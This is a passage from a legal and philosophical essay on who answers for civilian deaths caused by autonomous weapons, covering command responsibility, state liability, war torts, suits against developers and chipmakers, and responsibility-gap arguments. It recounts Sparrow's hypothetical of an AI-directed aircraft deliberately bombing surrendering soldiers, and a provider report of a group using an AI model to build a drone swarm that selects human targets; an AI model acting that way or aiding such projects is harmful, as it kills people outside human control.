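| She failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crime, or to report it to the authorities | She ignored the reports | She could have kept the drone on the ground, but nobody can prosecute it |
| The crime resulted from her failure to control the forces properly | The killings continued unchecked | There is no crime to connect to her failure |

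The case fails on the second row. Article 28 holds superiors responsible for crimes, and a machine does not commit crimes, so a commander can be careless about a drone in every way the other rows describe and still not meet the definition. Judges could hardly interpret "crimes" to include machine errors, since article 22 forbids them to extend a definition by analogy.

The doctrine still applies to the commander's superior. Suppose a general does nothing after learning that the commander keeps launching drones into civilian traffic, even though she knows whom they will hit. If her launches are crimes, he may be guilty under article 28, because she is a human subordinate.

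The general would also face a stricter test than the person who ordered the launch, because "should have known" is enough for him. The Yugoslavia tribunal's appeal judges had rejected that standard in the *Blaškić* case (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, 2026), requiring that information actually available to the superior put him on notice of offences. The Rome Statute is deliberately broader for military commanders, but civilian superiors, such as a defence minister, must have known of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. The general can be convicted for missing a crime that he should have noticed, but not for missing a software fault. The person who ordered the launch is still judged under article 30 on what she actually knew.

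### If she knew that most flagged vehicles would be civilian

Suppose the ICC has jurisdiction over a war between two states. In the first version, the commander has the figures from the earlier traffic example, in which 49 of every 68 flagged vehicles were civilian. She understands the figures, wants to destroy trucks, and launches.

The expected harm strongly supports a charge of disproportionate attack, because she can expect to destroy between two and three civilian vehicles for each truck. That looks clearly excessive unless the trucks are extremely valuable. But the prosecutor must also prove she knew the attack would cause such harm. If she sends a single drone that attacks the first vehicle it flags, the chance of hitting a civilian vehicle is 72%, and her lawyer could argue that this falls short of practical certainty.

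The argument fails if the commander launches five drones. If each destroys a different one of the 68 flagged vehicles, chosen at random, the chance that all five hit trucks is about one in 900, so civilian deaths are almost certain. A commander who launches one drone has the same attitude to civilians as one who launches five, yet it may be that only the second is guilty under article 30. This seems a poor way to separate the guilty from the innocent, but it follows from a test based on how certain the result was.

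A charge of attacking civilians would be harder to prove. The prosecutor could argue that someone who knowingly sends a weapon that mostly hits civilians has made them an object of her attack, even if she also had another. In one Congolese case reproduced by Case Matrix Network, ICC judges found substantial grounds to believe that a single attack had targeted both army positions and civilians. But other evidence in that case suggested that the attackers regarded the villagers as enemies, whereas the minibus commander would prefer that her drones hit only trucks. A court could convict her by following the ICC's practice of treating indiscriminate attacks as attacks on civilians, but it might decide that knowing civilians will die is different from aiming at them. Under *Galić* she would probably be guilty even if she sent only one drone, because she saw a very large risk and accepted it.

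Anyone who ordered her to launch, knowing what she knew, would be in the same legal position. An operator who had seen the figures could not use her order as a defence if it was manifestly unlawful. He might be a joint perpetrator, but convicting him only of aiding her would be harder, because article 25 requires an aider to act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. Someone who sold or approved the drone would also need that purpose to be guilty of aiding.

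### If she knew of good tests in different terrain

In the second version, testers found that in a desert with little traffic, 95% of flags were correct. The commander read the report and sent the drone to a road outside a town, where nobody had tested it and she didn't know the error rate.

The ICC would very likely acquit the commander of both crimes. She may have doubted the results, but she was not aware that civilians would be hit in the ordinary course of events. She may have been foolish to rely on the report, since good results in one setting are weak evidence about another, but a prosecutor would have to prove that she had realised this. Even if she had, she would only have been reckless unless she also thought that civilian deaths were almost inevitable.

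Under *Galić*, the result depends on what she was thinking. Suppose a staff officer warned her that local minibuses looked like trucks in infrared, and she answered, "We'll find out soon enough." A court could call that reckless. If nobody mentioned the risk and it never occurred to her, she was at most negligent. She could also use the reports of good tests to argue that a reasonable commander could have believed the drone would hit only trucks.

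The definition of recklessness is itself disputed. Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, discusses two questions about it. The first is whether the commander herself must have thought the risk was substantial, or whether it is enough that she recognised a risk the court considers substantial. The second is whether she must have foreseen harm to this kind of victim, or only civilian casualties in general. The first question could decide the case, because officers are used to risks that would horrify most civilians.

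An official who approved the drone for every kind of road based on desert tests might be more to blame than she was. But he would have the same defence, since he didn't know that civilians would be hit. There is a better chance of holding either of them to account in a military court. Many military codes punish neglect of duty, which could include ignoring the limits of a test, and prosecutors wouldn't have to prove a war crime. The sentence would usually be lighter, and only their own side could bring the case.

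### If she relied on an approved system with no warning sign

In the third version, testers tried the drone on similar roads with local vehicles, lawyers approved it for such roads, and the commander had someone watch the traffic. The software mistook this minibus for a truck because of an unusual roof rack that nobody had thought to test. The commander committed neither crime under the Rome Statute or *Galić*. She wasn't even negligent unless she overlooked something a careful officer would have checked.

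The verdict on the commander might be the same if somebody had hidden a warning from her, but the prosecutor could then investigate that person. If an official deleted the testers' warning because he wanted minibuses destroyed, he could be guilty of committing the crime through an innocent commander. More realistically, an official would delete it to keep a project on schedule and hope that nothing went wrong. The ICC probably wouldn't convict him for being reckless, although national law may punish him for falsifying an official document. He couldn't be convicted as the commander's accomplice either, because she committed no crime.

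Prosecuting a developer is harder. The ICC's elements require that the conduct took place "in the context of" an armed conflict and was associated with it. An engineer who wrote the faulty software in peacetime, three years before the war, could argue that her work fails that test. Prosecuting the lawyer who reviewed the drone would be unprecedented. Bo cites Gaeta's suggestion that if the duty to review new weapons also binds the individuals involved, a serious breach might make them criminally responsible, but Bo treats the conditions for this as an open question.

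If everyone in the chain of accountability was careful, there is nobody to convict. A law that made the commander guilty anyway would punish her for a mistake she had taken care to prevent. Whether the state owes the families compensation, or anyone deserves moral blame, is a separate question.

### Failing to stop an attack

All three commanders lost control at launch, but an officer who supervises a drone by radio might do nothing after seeing it turn towards a minibus. Bo doubts that current law clearly makes this a war crime. The statute describes the crimes as actions, such as directing or launching an attack, and its drafters deleted a general provision on omissions. Most national legal systems, however, can hold someone criminally liable for failing to act when she had a duty to. The protocol also obliges states to repress grave breaches that result from such failures.

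The duty to stop an attack could come from the rule that attackers must suspend it once it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The officer must also have been able to stop it. An officer with ten seconds and a working abort button could have done so, but one supervising twelve drones with three seconds for each probably couldn't. Bo expects more of these cases as people move from firing weapons to supervising them. States could settle the matter by making it a crime to knowingly fail to stop an unlawful attack, provided that the definition excludes people who had no real chance to stop it.

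### *Mind the Gap* and its critics

*Mind the Gap* (2015), written by Human Rights Watch with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, makes the best-known argument that criminal law fails when weapons select and engage targets without meaningful human control. Such a weapon could carry out the physical part of a war crime but could not form the intent, and international courts try only human beings. The commander would be directly responsible only if she deployed the weapon intending to commit a crime, which Human Rights Watch expects to be rare.

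*Mind the Gap* then sets out four obstacles to command responsibility. First, the robot commits no underlying crime. Second, the commander may have no warning of what it will do. Third, she cannot punish it and may be unable to prevent its attack. Fourth, she may lack effective control because the robot acts too fast or communications fail. Human Rights Watch concluded that states should ban these weapons. It repeated the accountability argument in *Making the Case* in 2016 and in *A Hazard to Human Rights* in 2025, where it linked the gap to victims' right to a remedy.

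The report is right about the first obstacle, but its claim that command responsibility would "never be available" with these weapons is too broad, because a superior can still be held responsible when a human subordinate uses one to commit a crime. Its account of direct responsibility is also too narrow. The commander who launches five drones in the first version doesn't want to kill civilians but knows that she will, and under article 30 that knowledge counts as intent to cause the deaths.

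On the second obstacle, *Mind the Gap* asks whether an unlawful act by one robot would put commanders on notice about others with the same programming. If the drones run the same version of the software, it plainly should. An error by one drone is good evidence that its copies will repeat it in similar conditions, whereas one soldier's crime is little evidence of what another will do. After the first minibus, a commander who launched the same drones over the same road would find it much harder to claim ignorance. The first error would count as evidence of her own knowledge under article 30, since a software error still isn't a crime by a subordinate.

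Several legal scholars think existing law is adequate or needs only modest changes. In a 2013 response to an earlier Human Rights Watch report, Michael Schmitt argued that a person who programs a weapon to commit war crimes is accountable for them, as is a commander who knows or should know about the programming and still allows the weapon's use. This is right, but it is the easy case, in which somebody planned the crime.

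Charles Dunlap, a retired US Air Force general and lawyer, argued in a reply to *Mind the Gap* that people who use a weapon have to understand reasonably well how it will behave, and that military law can punish those who don't bother to find out. His argument covers much of the second version of the minibus case. But it depends on an army's willingness to prosecute its own officers, and the families would see someone convicted of neglecting a duty rather than of a crime against the passengers.

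Peter Margulies wanted to adapt command responsibility instead. Under his standard of "dynamic diligence", commanders would have to keep reassessing an autonomous weapon's performance, adjust its limits and make sure that people could work with it properly. These duties are sensible for any army, but convicting commanders at the ICC for breaching them would require an amendment, because article 28 requires a crime by a subordinate.

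Jens David Ohlin thought a commander who used a machine to commit a crime could be responsible much as if she had used another person. He thought the main difficulty was reckless commanders, whom international criminal law is badly equipped to punish. Neha Jain, whose work Danaher explains, looked at the same doctrine of acting through another person. If a woman mixes poison into the sugar and asks her ten-year-old son to put some in his father's tea, the law holds her responsible and not the boy. The doctrine could treat a robot like the boy if the commander intended or knew what it would do. If its behaviour surprised her, prosecutors would need a standard based on recklessness or negligence.

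The Rome Statute refers to committing a crime through another *person*, so Jain's comparison doesn't fit its text exactly. This hardly matters if a court treats the drone as the commander's weapon. Ohlin's and Jain's arguments both come back to the situation in the minibus case, where a commander took a serious risk without knowing how it would turn out.

Marta Bo examined that commander's state of mind in *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021). She considered attacks with semi-autonomous weapons or AI support in which someone knowingly accepts the risk of hitting civilians. A standard of recklessness or *dolus eventualis* would capture what is criminal about this conduct better than a strict test of intent. But she found that even these lower standards would fail in most situations where people and machines work together, because the machine changes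 what the people can perceive and foresee. For example, an officer who sees only the label "military truck" may not know about the risk that a prosecutor says she accepted.

This is a serious objection to the view that a crime of recklessness would be enough. Commanders would be guilty of it only if somebody had told them about the risk, so it works best alongside a duty to report error rates in a usable form. Without that duty, the crime could give armies a reason to keep their officers ignorant. Deliberate ignorance shouldn't protect them, and some national courts treat it as knowledge, but article 30 doesn't mention it.

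There is a good case for adding the crime anyway. The law already permits commanders to take some risks with civilian lives, so the definition would have to cover only serious and unjustified risks, or almost every commander would be a suspect. Danaher mentions the worry that making commanders liable too easily would discourage people from developing and using weapons that might bring benefits. A high threshold would reduce that danger. States should write the crime into the statute themselves, because judges who stretched the present wording would be convicting people of something that was not clearly a crime when they did it.

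### Accidents without autonomous weapons

People can also kill civilians with ordinary weapons without committing a crime. Kevin Jon Heller, whose 2023 article Bo discusses in a reply, gives the examples of a normally reliable cruise missile that malfunctions and a soldier who attacks a vehicle he genuinely believes is an enemy tank. Neither the missile's operator nor the soldier has the state of mind required for a war crime. If the officers who approved the strike on the school in Minab really believed that it was still part of a military compound, they have the same defence, even if no machine chose the target.

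Heller argues that the accountability gap created by autonomous weapons matters only if it is larger than the one armies already accept. He expects it to be smaller, because he thinks the weapons will misidentify fewer targets. Bo replies that armies don't publish the figures on human error needed for that comparison. She also objects to accepting the existing gap as inevitable. She quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe how even an ordinary strike can leave nobody feeling at fault. The commander relies on the intelligence, and the person preparing the target blames the commander for demanding a low casualty estimate. Calling the result a mistake can hide failures that somebody could have corrected.

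"Larger" can also refer to either the number or the share of wrongful deaths for which nobody is guilty. Suppose soldiers wrongly kill 100 civilians and 20 of those deaths are crimes, while autonomous weapons on the same missions wrongly kill 40 and none of the deaths is a crime. The number falls from 80 to 40, but the share rises from 80% to 100%. Heller's argument is convincing if the number matters most, as it presumably would to the people who survive. Someone who thinks each wrongful death requires a guilty person would look at the share, but criminal law has never guaranteed a guilty person for accidental deaths.

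A soldier who mistakes another vehicle for a tank usually discovers his error when he sees the wreck, but a software fault can make an autonomous weapon repeat the same mistake. The defence of accident should therefore weaken each time the fault recurs. That depends on the army investigating the first mistaken strike and telling its commanders what went wrong. If a weapon hits a minibus by mistake and the army doesn't do this, the next commander whose weapon hits one can truthfully say that nobody warned her, and a court may have to acquit her too.

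## Holding states and companies liable

Even if nobody in the minibus case committed a crime, the passengers' families might have a claim against the commander's state or the company that built the drone, because such claims don't depend on finding a guilty person.

### How a state answers for its forces

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rules on state responsibility in a set of articles in 2001. International courts treat most of these articles as customary law, although the articles are not a treaty. Under these rules, a state commits a wrongful act if conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. It then owes full reparation.

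Attributing a killing to a state is usually the easy part of holding it liable, because soldiers and officials act for the state even when they exceed their authority or disobey orders. In *War Torts*, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2016) argues that an autonomous weapon's actions are attributable to the state that fields it, whether the weapon is compared to a rifle or to a soldier. Attribution in the minibus case doesn't depend on that comparison, because an officer launched the drone. Attribution would be harder if a militia had launched it, because a state is generally responsible for what private people do only if they exercise its powers or act on its instructions or under its control.

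The rules generally do not require intent to harm for a breach, though this depends on the particular obligation. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2022), a state could in theory be responsible if its agents violate any rule of IHL that applies to developing or using an autonomous weapon. A state that never reviewed the drone would therefore have breached article 36 of Additional Protocol I before the drone flew, though a claim for the deaths would also have to link them to the missing review.

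Reparation can take several forms. Restitution restores the earlier situation, which is impossible when someone has been killed. Compensation covers losses that can be valued in money, such as the lost income of a parent who was killed. Satisfaction may be an apology or an acknowledgement of the breach. A state may also have to guarantee that it won't repeat the wrong, which could mean withdrawing the faulty software.

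Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict that violates the Geneva Conventions or the protocol must pay compensation "if the case demands", and is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces. The United States has not joined the protocol, but it is bound by the Hague Convention of 1907, which contains almost the same rule.

### Whether an honest error breaks the law

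A state owes reparation only if it broke a rule, and a mistake by a drone may not amount to a breach. The rules on precautions and proportionality impose duties of care, so a state can comply with both and still kill the wrong people.

The rule of distinction is less clear. On one reading, a state breaks it whenever its forces attack a civilian vehicle, whatever they believed. On another, the rule forbids making civilians the object of an attack, and an officer who reasonably took the minibus for a truck hasn't done that. The second reading fits the rest of the law better, because a duty to do everything *feasible* to verify a target would add little if every mistake were already a breach.

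A state can be liable for an accident. In 1998, bombs from two Eritrean aircraft hit a neighbourhood around a school in the Ethiopian city of Mekele. Eritrea said it had been aiming at the airport. The claims commission the two countries set up after their war did not find that Eritrea had targeted the neighbourhood deliberately, and it considered the possibility that both aircraft's computers held the same wrong data. But it held Eritrea liable for failing to take all feasible precautions.

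State responsibility can also combine failures that a criminal court has to consider separately. Suppose an official deleted the testers' warning about minibuses and the commander launched without knowing of it. Even if none of them committed a war crime, they all acted for the same state, which knew about the risk and sent the drone to a public road anyway. There is a strong case that the state failed to take feasible precautions.

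If instead everyone took care and an unusual roof rack fooled the software, there was probably no breach. Without a breach, the state would owe the families nothing under existing law. In *War Torts*, a later article with the same short title, Crootof (2022) calls this an accountability gap built into the law of armed conflict, since nobody is liable for lawful harm that nobody intended.

### Why victims seldom receive anything

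Even when a state has clearly broken the law, victims' families usually can't make it pay. Article 91 doesn't specify who may claim compensation. On the traditional view, the right belongs to the victims' state, which can give it up in a peace settlement or decide the claim isn't worth a diplomatic quarrel.

The families could sue in the attacking state's courts. Human Rights Watch examined this option under American law, which is relatively favorable to people seeking damages. The US government lets people sue it for many wrongs, but it kept its immunity for policy choices, its forces' wartime combat activities, and claims that arise abroad. Any of these exceptions could block a suit over the minibus. German courts rejected claims over a 2009 airstrike that a German colonel ordered near Kunduz, Afghanistan.

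A foreign state is normally immune from suit in the courts of the families' own country. In 2012 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) upheld Germany's immunity in Italian courts even for war crimes by German forces in the Second World War. Only states can bring cases before the ICJ, and both sides must have consented to its jurisdiction. Crootof reported in 2016 that 72 of the UN's 193 members had accepted that jurisdiction in general, and that China, France, Russia and the United States had not. The International Criminal Court can order reparations, but only from a person it has convicted.

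The destruction of Iran Air flight 655 shows how these obstacles combine. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down the airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Crootof writes that the ship's new Aegis combat system had mislabelled the airliner as a fighter, and that the crew authorised the shot despite data suggesting the plane was no threat. American courts refused to hear claims by victims' heirs. Iran took the case to the ICJ, where the United States contested the court's jurisdiction before agreeing in 1996 to pay the families $61.8 million without admitting fault.

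States often prefer to pay voluntarily. Between 2001 and early 2007 the United States paid about $32 million to Afghan and Iraqi civilians whom it had injured or whose relatives it had killed. Such payments can arrive much sooner than a court judgment. But the state decides whom to pay and how much, and it doesn't have to explain what happened.

The families of the three people killed in the Zaporizhzhia strike have an unusual opportunity to file a claim with the Council of Europe's Register of Damage for Ukraine. The register, created in 2023, records claims for deaths caused by Russia's wrongful acts since February 2022. Because the invasion itself counts as wrongful, the families could probably file without proving how the drone chose its target. But the register has no money to pay them.

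### Crootof's war torts

A tort is a civil wrong, such as careless driving, for which the victim can claim damages. Crootof's 2016 article defines war torts as serious violations of IHL that give rise to state responsibility. The same act can be both a war crime and a war tort. She wants states to be strictly liable for war torts by their autonomous weapons, so victims would not have to prove that anyone was careless. The state could reduce what it owed only by proving that a victim had knowingly taken an unreasonable risk.

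One of her reasons is that carelessness would be nearly impossible to prove, because so many people shape the software and its behavior is so hard to predict. The Patriot inquiries showed that this is too pessimistic, but those investigators had access to an intact system and its crew. The minibus families would have a wreck, and most of the other evidence would belong to the state they were suing.

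Her stronger reason concerns incentives. Suppose a flight over a public road has a 10% chance of destroying a minibus, for which the state would owe $2 million. Sending another aircraft to check the road first costs $50,000 and lowers the chance to 2%.

| | Cost of the check | Expected compensation under strict liability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | $0 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Check first | $50,000 | $40,000 | $90,000 |

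A strictly liable state saves money by checking. Under a negligence rule, a state would also check if families could prove when it hadn't, but it would then owe nothing for the accidents that still happened. Suppose destroying a truck is worth $70,000 to the army. Under a negligence rule the army would fly, because it would pay only $50,000 for the check. Under strict liability it would also have to pay for the remaining accidents, bringing the cost of the flight to $90,000, so it would leave the truck alone. Both rules make states more careful on each flight, but strict liability also gives them a reason to fly less often. Crootof hopes that strict liability would also encourage states to protect the weapons against hacking.

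The prospect of paying compensation may not deter an army from a risky strike. Destroying a truck carrying rockets towards a city might be worth far more to it than any compensation, and the money would probably come from the treasury rather than the unit that launched the drone. A state could give people closer to the decision a financial reason to be careful by taking the money from the weapons programme's budget.

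Applying strict liability only to autonomous weapons creates another problem. Crootof treats these weapons as a test case and suggests that negligence may suit other weapons better. But suppose that shelling the road would kill twice as many civilians as using the drone. An army that was strictly liable for the drone, but liable for shells only when careless, would have a financial reason to choose the shells. Applying the same rule to both would avoid this.

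Her 2016 definition also doesn't help the families when the state took every feasible precaution and broke no rule, because it limits strict liability to serious violations of IHL. The 2022 article addresses this by proposing that states pay for civilian harm from lawful acts as well.

#### Money without blame

Human Rights Watch objects that compensation is different from accountability. It compares the idea to no-fault schemes for people injured by vaccines, which exist to keep a risky but useful product in use. Families would receive money, but nobody would condemn the killing or recognise that they had been wronged. A rich state might also treat the payments as a running cost. Payments of $32 million over about six years were trivial compared with the cost of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq.

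Crootof replies in part that war torts would exist alongside war crimes, so a commander who deliberately attacked civilians would still face prosecution. She also thinks states object less to paying, as the United States did after flight 655, than to moral blame, so a clear distinction between the two might make them more willing to accept responsibility in public. She warns that if nobody is liable after a disaster, public anger may lead courts to stretch criminal law to cover people who did nothing criminal.

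The reply answers the claim that payments would replace punishment, since in the hard cases there is no guilty person to punish. It is a weaker answer to the worry that states will treat payments as a running cost, because that depends on how much they have to pay. It also doesn't ensure that anyone explains the attack. If the families only have to prove that the drone killed their relatives, the state can pay quickly and never disclose the deleted warning. A war torts treaty should therefore require the state to publish the cause of the error as well as pay for it, which would also make the payment more than the price of an attack.

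Someone would have to bring the claims, and Crootof suggests a special tribunal where independent "International Representative Plaintiffs" could sue on behalf of victims, much as prosecutors bring criminal cases. States might accept this tribunal's narrow powers more readily than the ICJ's general jurisdiction. But no state has to join, and the heaviest users of these weapons would have the most to lose by joining.

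### Suing the company that built the drone

Product liability law makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products. A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its design, such as a car built with a faulty brake. It has a design defect when the design itself creates an unreasonable risk that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced.

Courts can infer a defect when brakes fail, because sound brakes don't fail. Human Rights Watch argues that courts couldn't infer one from civilian deaths, since international humanitarian law permits some of them and the weapon might have worked as intended. This argument is less convincing if the log shows that the software classified a minibus as a truck. Even then, one error doesn't prove a defect if the developer promised a false-alarm rate of 0.5% and the software met it. Victims' families would have a stronger case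 if they showed that an alternative design, such as a higher threshold or a separate category for minibuses, would have prevented the shot. In 2015 Human Rights Watch expected few comparable weapons to exist and doubted that American law treated software as a product that could have a manufacturing defect. By 2026 several companies were selling target-recognition software, which should make comparisons easier. The European Union's revised product liability directive, which member states must apply from December 2026, expressly covers software.

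In the United States, the manufacturer may have a defence under *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 Supreme Court case about a serviceman killed in a military helicopter crash. A contractor is protected if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the contractor warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not. Without this defence, contractors would pay damages for the government's design choices and pass the cost back to it in their prices.

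For years some American courts went further and blocked almost any suit against a contractor that was part of combat operations. The US Supreme Court rejected that approach by six votes to three in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). An Afghan worker employed by Fluor at Bagram Airfield, who was secretly a Taliban operative, had built a bomb there and killed five people. The army mainly blamed Fluor's poor supervision. The court held that an injured soldier's suit could go ahead because the military had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct he complained of. It read *Boyle* as protecting a contractor only when the government directed the conduct at issue. According to the law firm Freshfields, the dissenting judges worried that such cases could require classified documents and the cross-examination of commanders.

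Human Rights Watch's account of contractors' immunity is therefore partly out of date, though *Hencely* concerned a service contract and not the design of a weapon. In the minibus case, the developer would have a good defence if the army knew about the confusion with minibuses and ordered a threshold of 0.80 anyway, but not if the developer hid its own test results or delivered a different version of the software. Deciding which happened would require the same records that an investigator needs, and the government could withhold them as state secrets.

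Criminal complicity covers fewer cases. The International Criminal Court tries only people, so it could charge an executive but not the company. National courts have convicted suppliers who knew what their customers were doing, including Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman who sold Iraq chemicals that it used to make mustard gas. But if the minibus commander made an honest mistake, she committed no crime, so an executive who sold a drone he knew was badly tested would not be guilty of complicity.

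### Parts and models with many uses

A company that builds a drone knows it is making a weapon, but the maker of a chip inside it may not. The drone in the Zaporizhzhia strike reportedly used a small Nvidia computer. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) notes that the computer is not sold in Russia but is available from resellers. After an earlier report about its hardware in Russian drones, Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that the modules are consumer products for students, developers and start-ups. It promised to cut off any distributor it found violating US export controls.

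Lawsuits in Texas test whether that is enough, although Nvidia is not among the companies sued. Euromaidan Press (2025) reports that Ukrainian civilians sued Intel, AMD, Texas Instruments and the distributor Mouser Electronics in December 2025 over chips found in Russian missiles and Iranian-made drones. The plaintiffs allege, in a passage of the complaint quoted by the Texas Lawbook, that governments, investigators and journalists had given the companies "extensive notice" of the diversion. The companies replied that they had no part in planning or carrying out foreign military operations, and that the plaintiffs hadn't shown which chips were in which missile, according to a Dallas Morning News report relayed by Novyny.LIVE.

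The suits have gone badly so far. A federal judge dismissed the claims in July but let the plaintiffs try again (Brewer, 2026, *Ukrainian Civilian Suit Against Semiconductor Cos. Dismissed*). At a hearing on 6 November, the judge asked what duty the companies owed under Texas law and seemed hesitant to accept that there was one (Brewer, 2026, *Judge Doubts Ukrainians Can Tie Semiconductors To Strikes*).

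The judge's caution is understandable, because few chipmakers could sell anything if they had to pay whenever a stranger put their product into a weapon. But a company that keeps supplying a distributor after learning that the distributor sells to Russian drone makers knows about a particular risk and can reduce it at little cost. Serial numbers on recovered modules might identify such a distributor. For Zaporizhzhia, the families would also have to show that the module came from the fatal drone, which the published evidence doesn't settle.

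AI models raise a similar question. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude model for fully autonomous weapons, but its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a group in Russia that used Claude to write software for a swarm of explosive drones. The group began work in mid-May on a design in which a small model on each drone could select targets, including people, and trigger the detonation without a human. It trained the recognition software on Ukrainian combat footage and tested parts of the system in simulation and on real circuit boards. Anthropic banned the accounts. It judged that the members were probably freelancers and "not a Russian state entity", and could not verify their claim that the defence ministry and others had given them money.

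The swarm Anthropic describes has no known connection with the Zaporizhzhia strike. Readers could easily assume one, because Castellanos-Jankiewicz's link for the three deaths leads to a Guardian briefing with a headline about Anthropic's findings. Anthropic reports no combat use of the swarm. Its account is first-hand, but Anthropic is an interested party and outsiders can't inspect the conversations.

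Freelancers' work is not automatically Russia's conduct, but if the Russian army later used their software, Russia would be responsible for that use regardless of who wrote it. Anthropic's liability would be doubtful, since it didn't want the work done and, as far as is known, didn't knowingly allow it. But a model provider can watch how customers use its product, which a chipmaker can't do after a sale. That supports a duty to look for weapons projects and stop those it finds, but not a duty to catch all of them, because users can split a project into tasks that each look harmless. Eight of the nine accounts that Anthropic linked to the group had done only ordinary freelance work.

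### Who would pay for the minibus

The different claims would produce different payments, and success would establish different facts about the attack.

| Route | Who would pay | To whom | What success would prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| State responsibility | The commander's state | The passengers' state, which might keep the money | The attacking state broke a rule, such as the duty to verify |
| War torts, if a treaty adopted them | The commander's state | The families | Under the 2016 proposal, a serious violation by the drone; under the 2022 one, civilian harm |
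| Voluntary payment | The commander's state | The families it chose | Nothing |
| Product liability | The developer or its insurer | The families | A defect in the drone caused the deaths |
| Negligence by a supplier | The chipmaker, distributor or model provider | The families | The supplier carelessly let its product reach the drone's makers |
| Complicity | A convicted executive, if the court ordered it | The families | Somebody committed a crime and the executive knowingly helped |

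The families might prefer a quick war torts payment to ten years of litigation. If they mainly want to know why the drone attacked the minibus, a contested suit against the developer might serve them better, because a court could order the developer to produce its test results. They would learn least from a suit against the chipmaker, because it would be about sales and export controls.

### Rules that reach beyond intent

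Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that the law needs new rules that don't depend on what an individual intended. He cites the Zaporizhzhia strike, where the operators had selected a category of target rather than a victim. He adds that in a swarm, the choice of target may come from many machines exchanging data, whereas international humanitarian law treats each attack as the result of a distinct decision. He wants enforceable duties for states that field unpredictable weapons, and liability for the companies that build them.

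He is right that intent is a poor basis for dealing with these errors, but he understates how much of the law already applies without proof of intent. A state can breach its duty to take precautions even if nobody wanted civilians to die, and sending a swarm whose behavior it cannot predict into a town would be good evidence of a breach. For states, the shortage of courts that can hear such claims and the lack of a right for families to bring them are more serious problems than any shortage of legal duties. A new treaty that only restated the duties would solve neither problem.

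His case for company liability is stronger, because international law imposes few direct duties on companies, and national law often protects those that supply armies. The rule would need to distinguish between companies. A developer that chooses the training images and the threshold has enough control over the weapon to justify strict liability, except where the army insisted on a setting after a clear warning. Makers of general-purpose chips and models should become liable only when they ignore specific signs that somebody is using their products in weapons.

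## Whether anyone is morally responsible when no one intended the killing

Paying the families would not settle whether anyone deserves moral blame for the passengers' deaths. Often somebody does. An official who deleted the testers' warning about minibuses is to blame even if no court can convict him. Blame is harder to assign when everyone was careful, as in the version of the minibus case in which an unusual roof rack caused a well-tested drone to misidentify the vehicle. Some philosophers hold that nobody is responsible for such a killing, and that it is therefore wrong for armies to use weapons that lead to such killings.

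### Machines that learn

Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He started from the ordinary view that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires that they know the relevant facts, can decide freely and have other options. With most machines, the manufacturer hands control to the user through the instructions. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

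Matthias thinks that machines that learn during use upset this arrangement. He imagines a vehicle on Mars that films the ground, records how easy each stretch was to cross, and uses these records to choose its route. It drives into a hole. The technician on Earth did not steer it there, and the programmer can reply that the method was sound and that the vehicle relied on experience it gathered on Mars. Machines that learn by trial and error have to make mistakes to improve, so a mistake doesn't show that anyone programmed them badly. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap.

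This argument moves too quickly from the single error to the decision to use the machine. Someone chose to send a vehicle that would learn by making mistakes, even if nobody could have steered it around that hole. Matthias comes close to admitting this in his notes, where he writes that a company selling lifts that learn might be responsible for failing to warn buyers. He also writes that a society may decide to accept the known errors of a program that diagnoses cancer because of its benefits, but the minibus passengers' society made no such decision about the drone.

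The drone in the minibus case also doesn't learn during its flight, so testers can measure its errors beforehand. Matthias's argument applies best to weapons that retrain themselves after approval. But a responsibility gap can arise without a learning machine. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, point out that bureaucracies and companies can also cause harm for which no individual is to blame. Matthias later told The Irish Times (2023) that society would have to take on big technology firms and wealthy people who can afford to break the rules in order to close the gap. Rule-breaking is a different problem from a responsibility gap, because the people who break the rules may plainly be to blame.

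### Sparrow's argument

In "Killer Robots", Robert Sparrow imagined an aircraft, directed by an advanced AI, deliberately bombing enemy soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. The AI has reasons, but none that could justify the attack. A human pilot would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asked who should face one in this case.

1. In a just war, there must be someone whom it is fair to hold responsible for each death.
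2. It is unfair to hold the programmer responsible, because he built the weapon to learn and to act in ways that he cannot predict or control.
3. It is unfair to hold the commander responsible, because she did not control the weapon's choice, just as she isn't responsible for a soldier who disobeys her.
4. It makes no sense to hold the machine responsible, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it.
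5. Nobody else is a suitable candidate.

Conclusion: armies may not use such weapons.

Sharkey worried that so many people contribute to a killing that it is hard to decide who should answer for it. Sparrow made the stronger claim that even an inquiry with perfect records would find nobody responsible. According to *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015), he also thought that a machine that could suffer would probably be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a human soldier would save nothing.

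Sparrow based the first premise on an idea of respect from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that whatever someone intentionally does to another person, even an enemy, should express an attitude to him as a person. Sparrow inferred that when an enemy is killed, somebody must be responsible for killing him.

### The kind of autonomy the argument needs

Sparrow thinks autonomy comes in degrees. The person in charge of a simple machine is responsible for what it does, while an adult human is responsible for her own acts. Sparrow places child soldiers in a grey area between the two, where agents can act for reasons well enough that others are not responsible for what they do, but not well enough to be responsible themselves.

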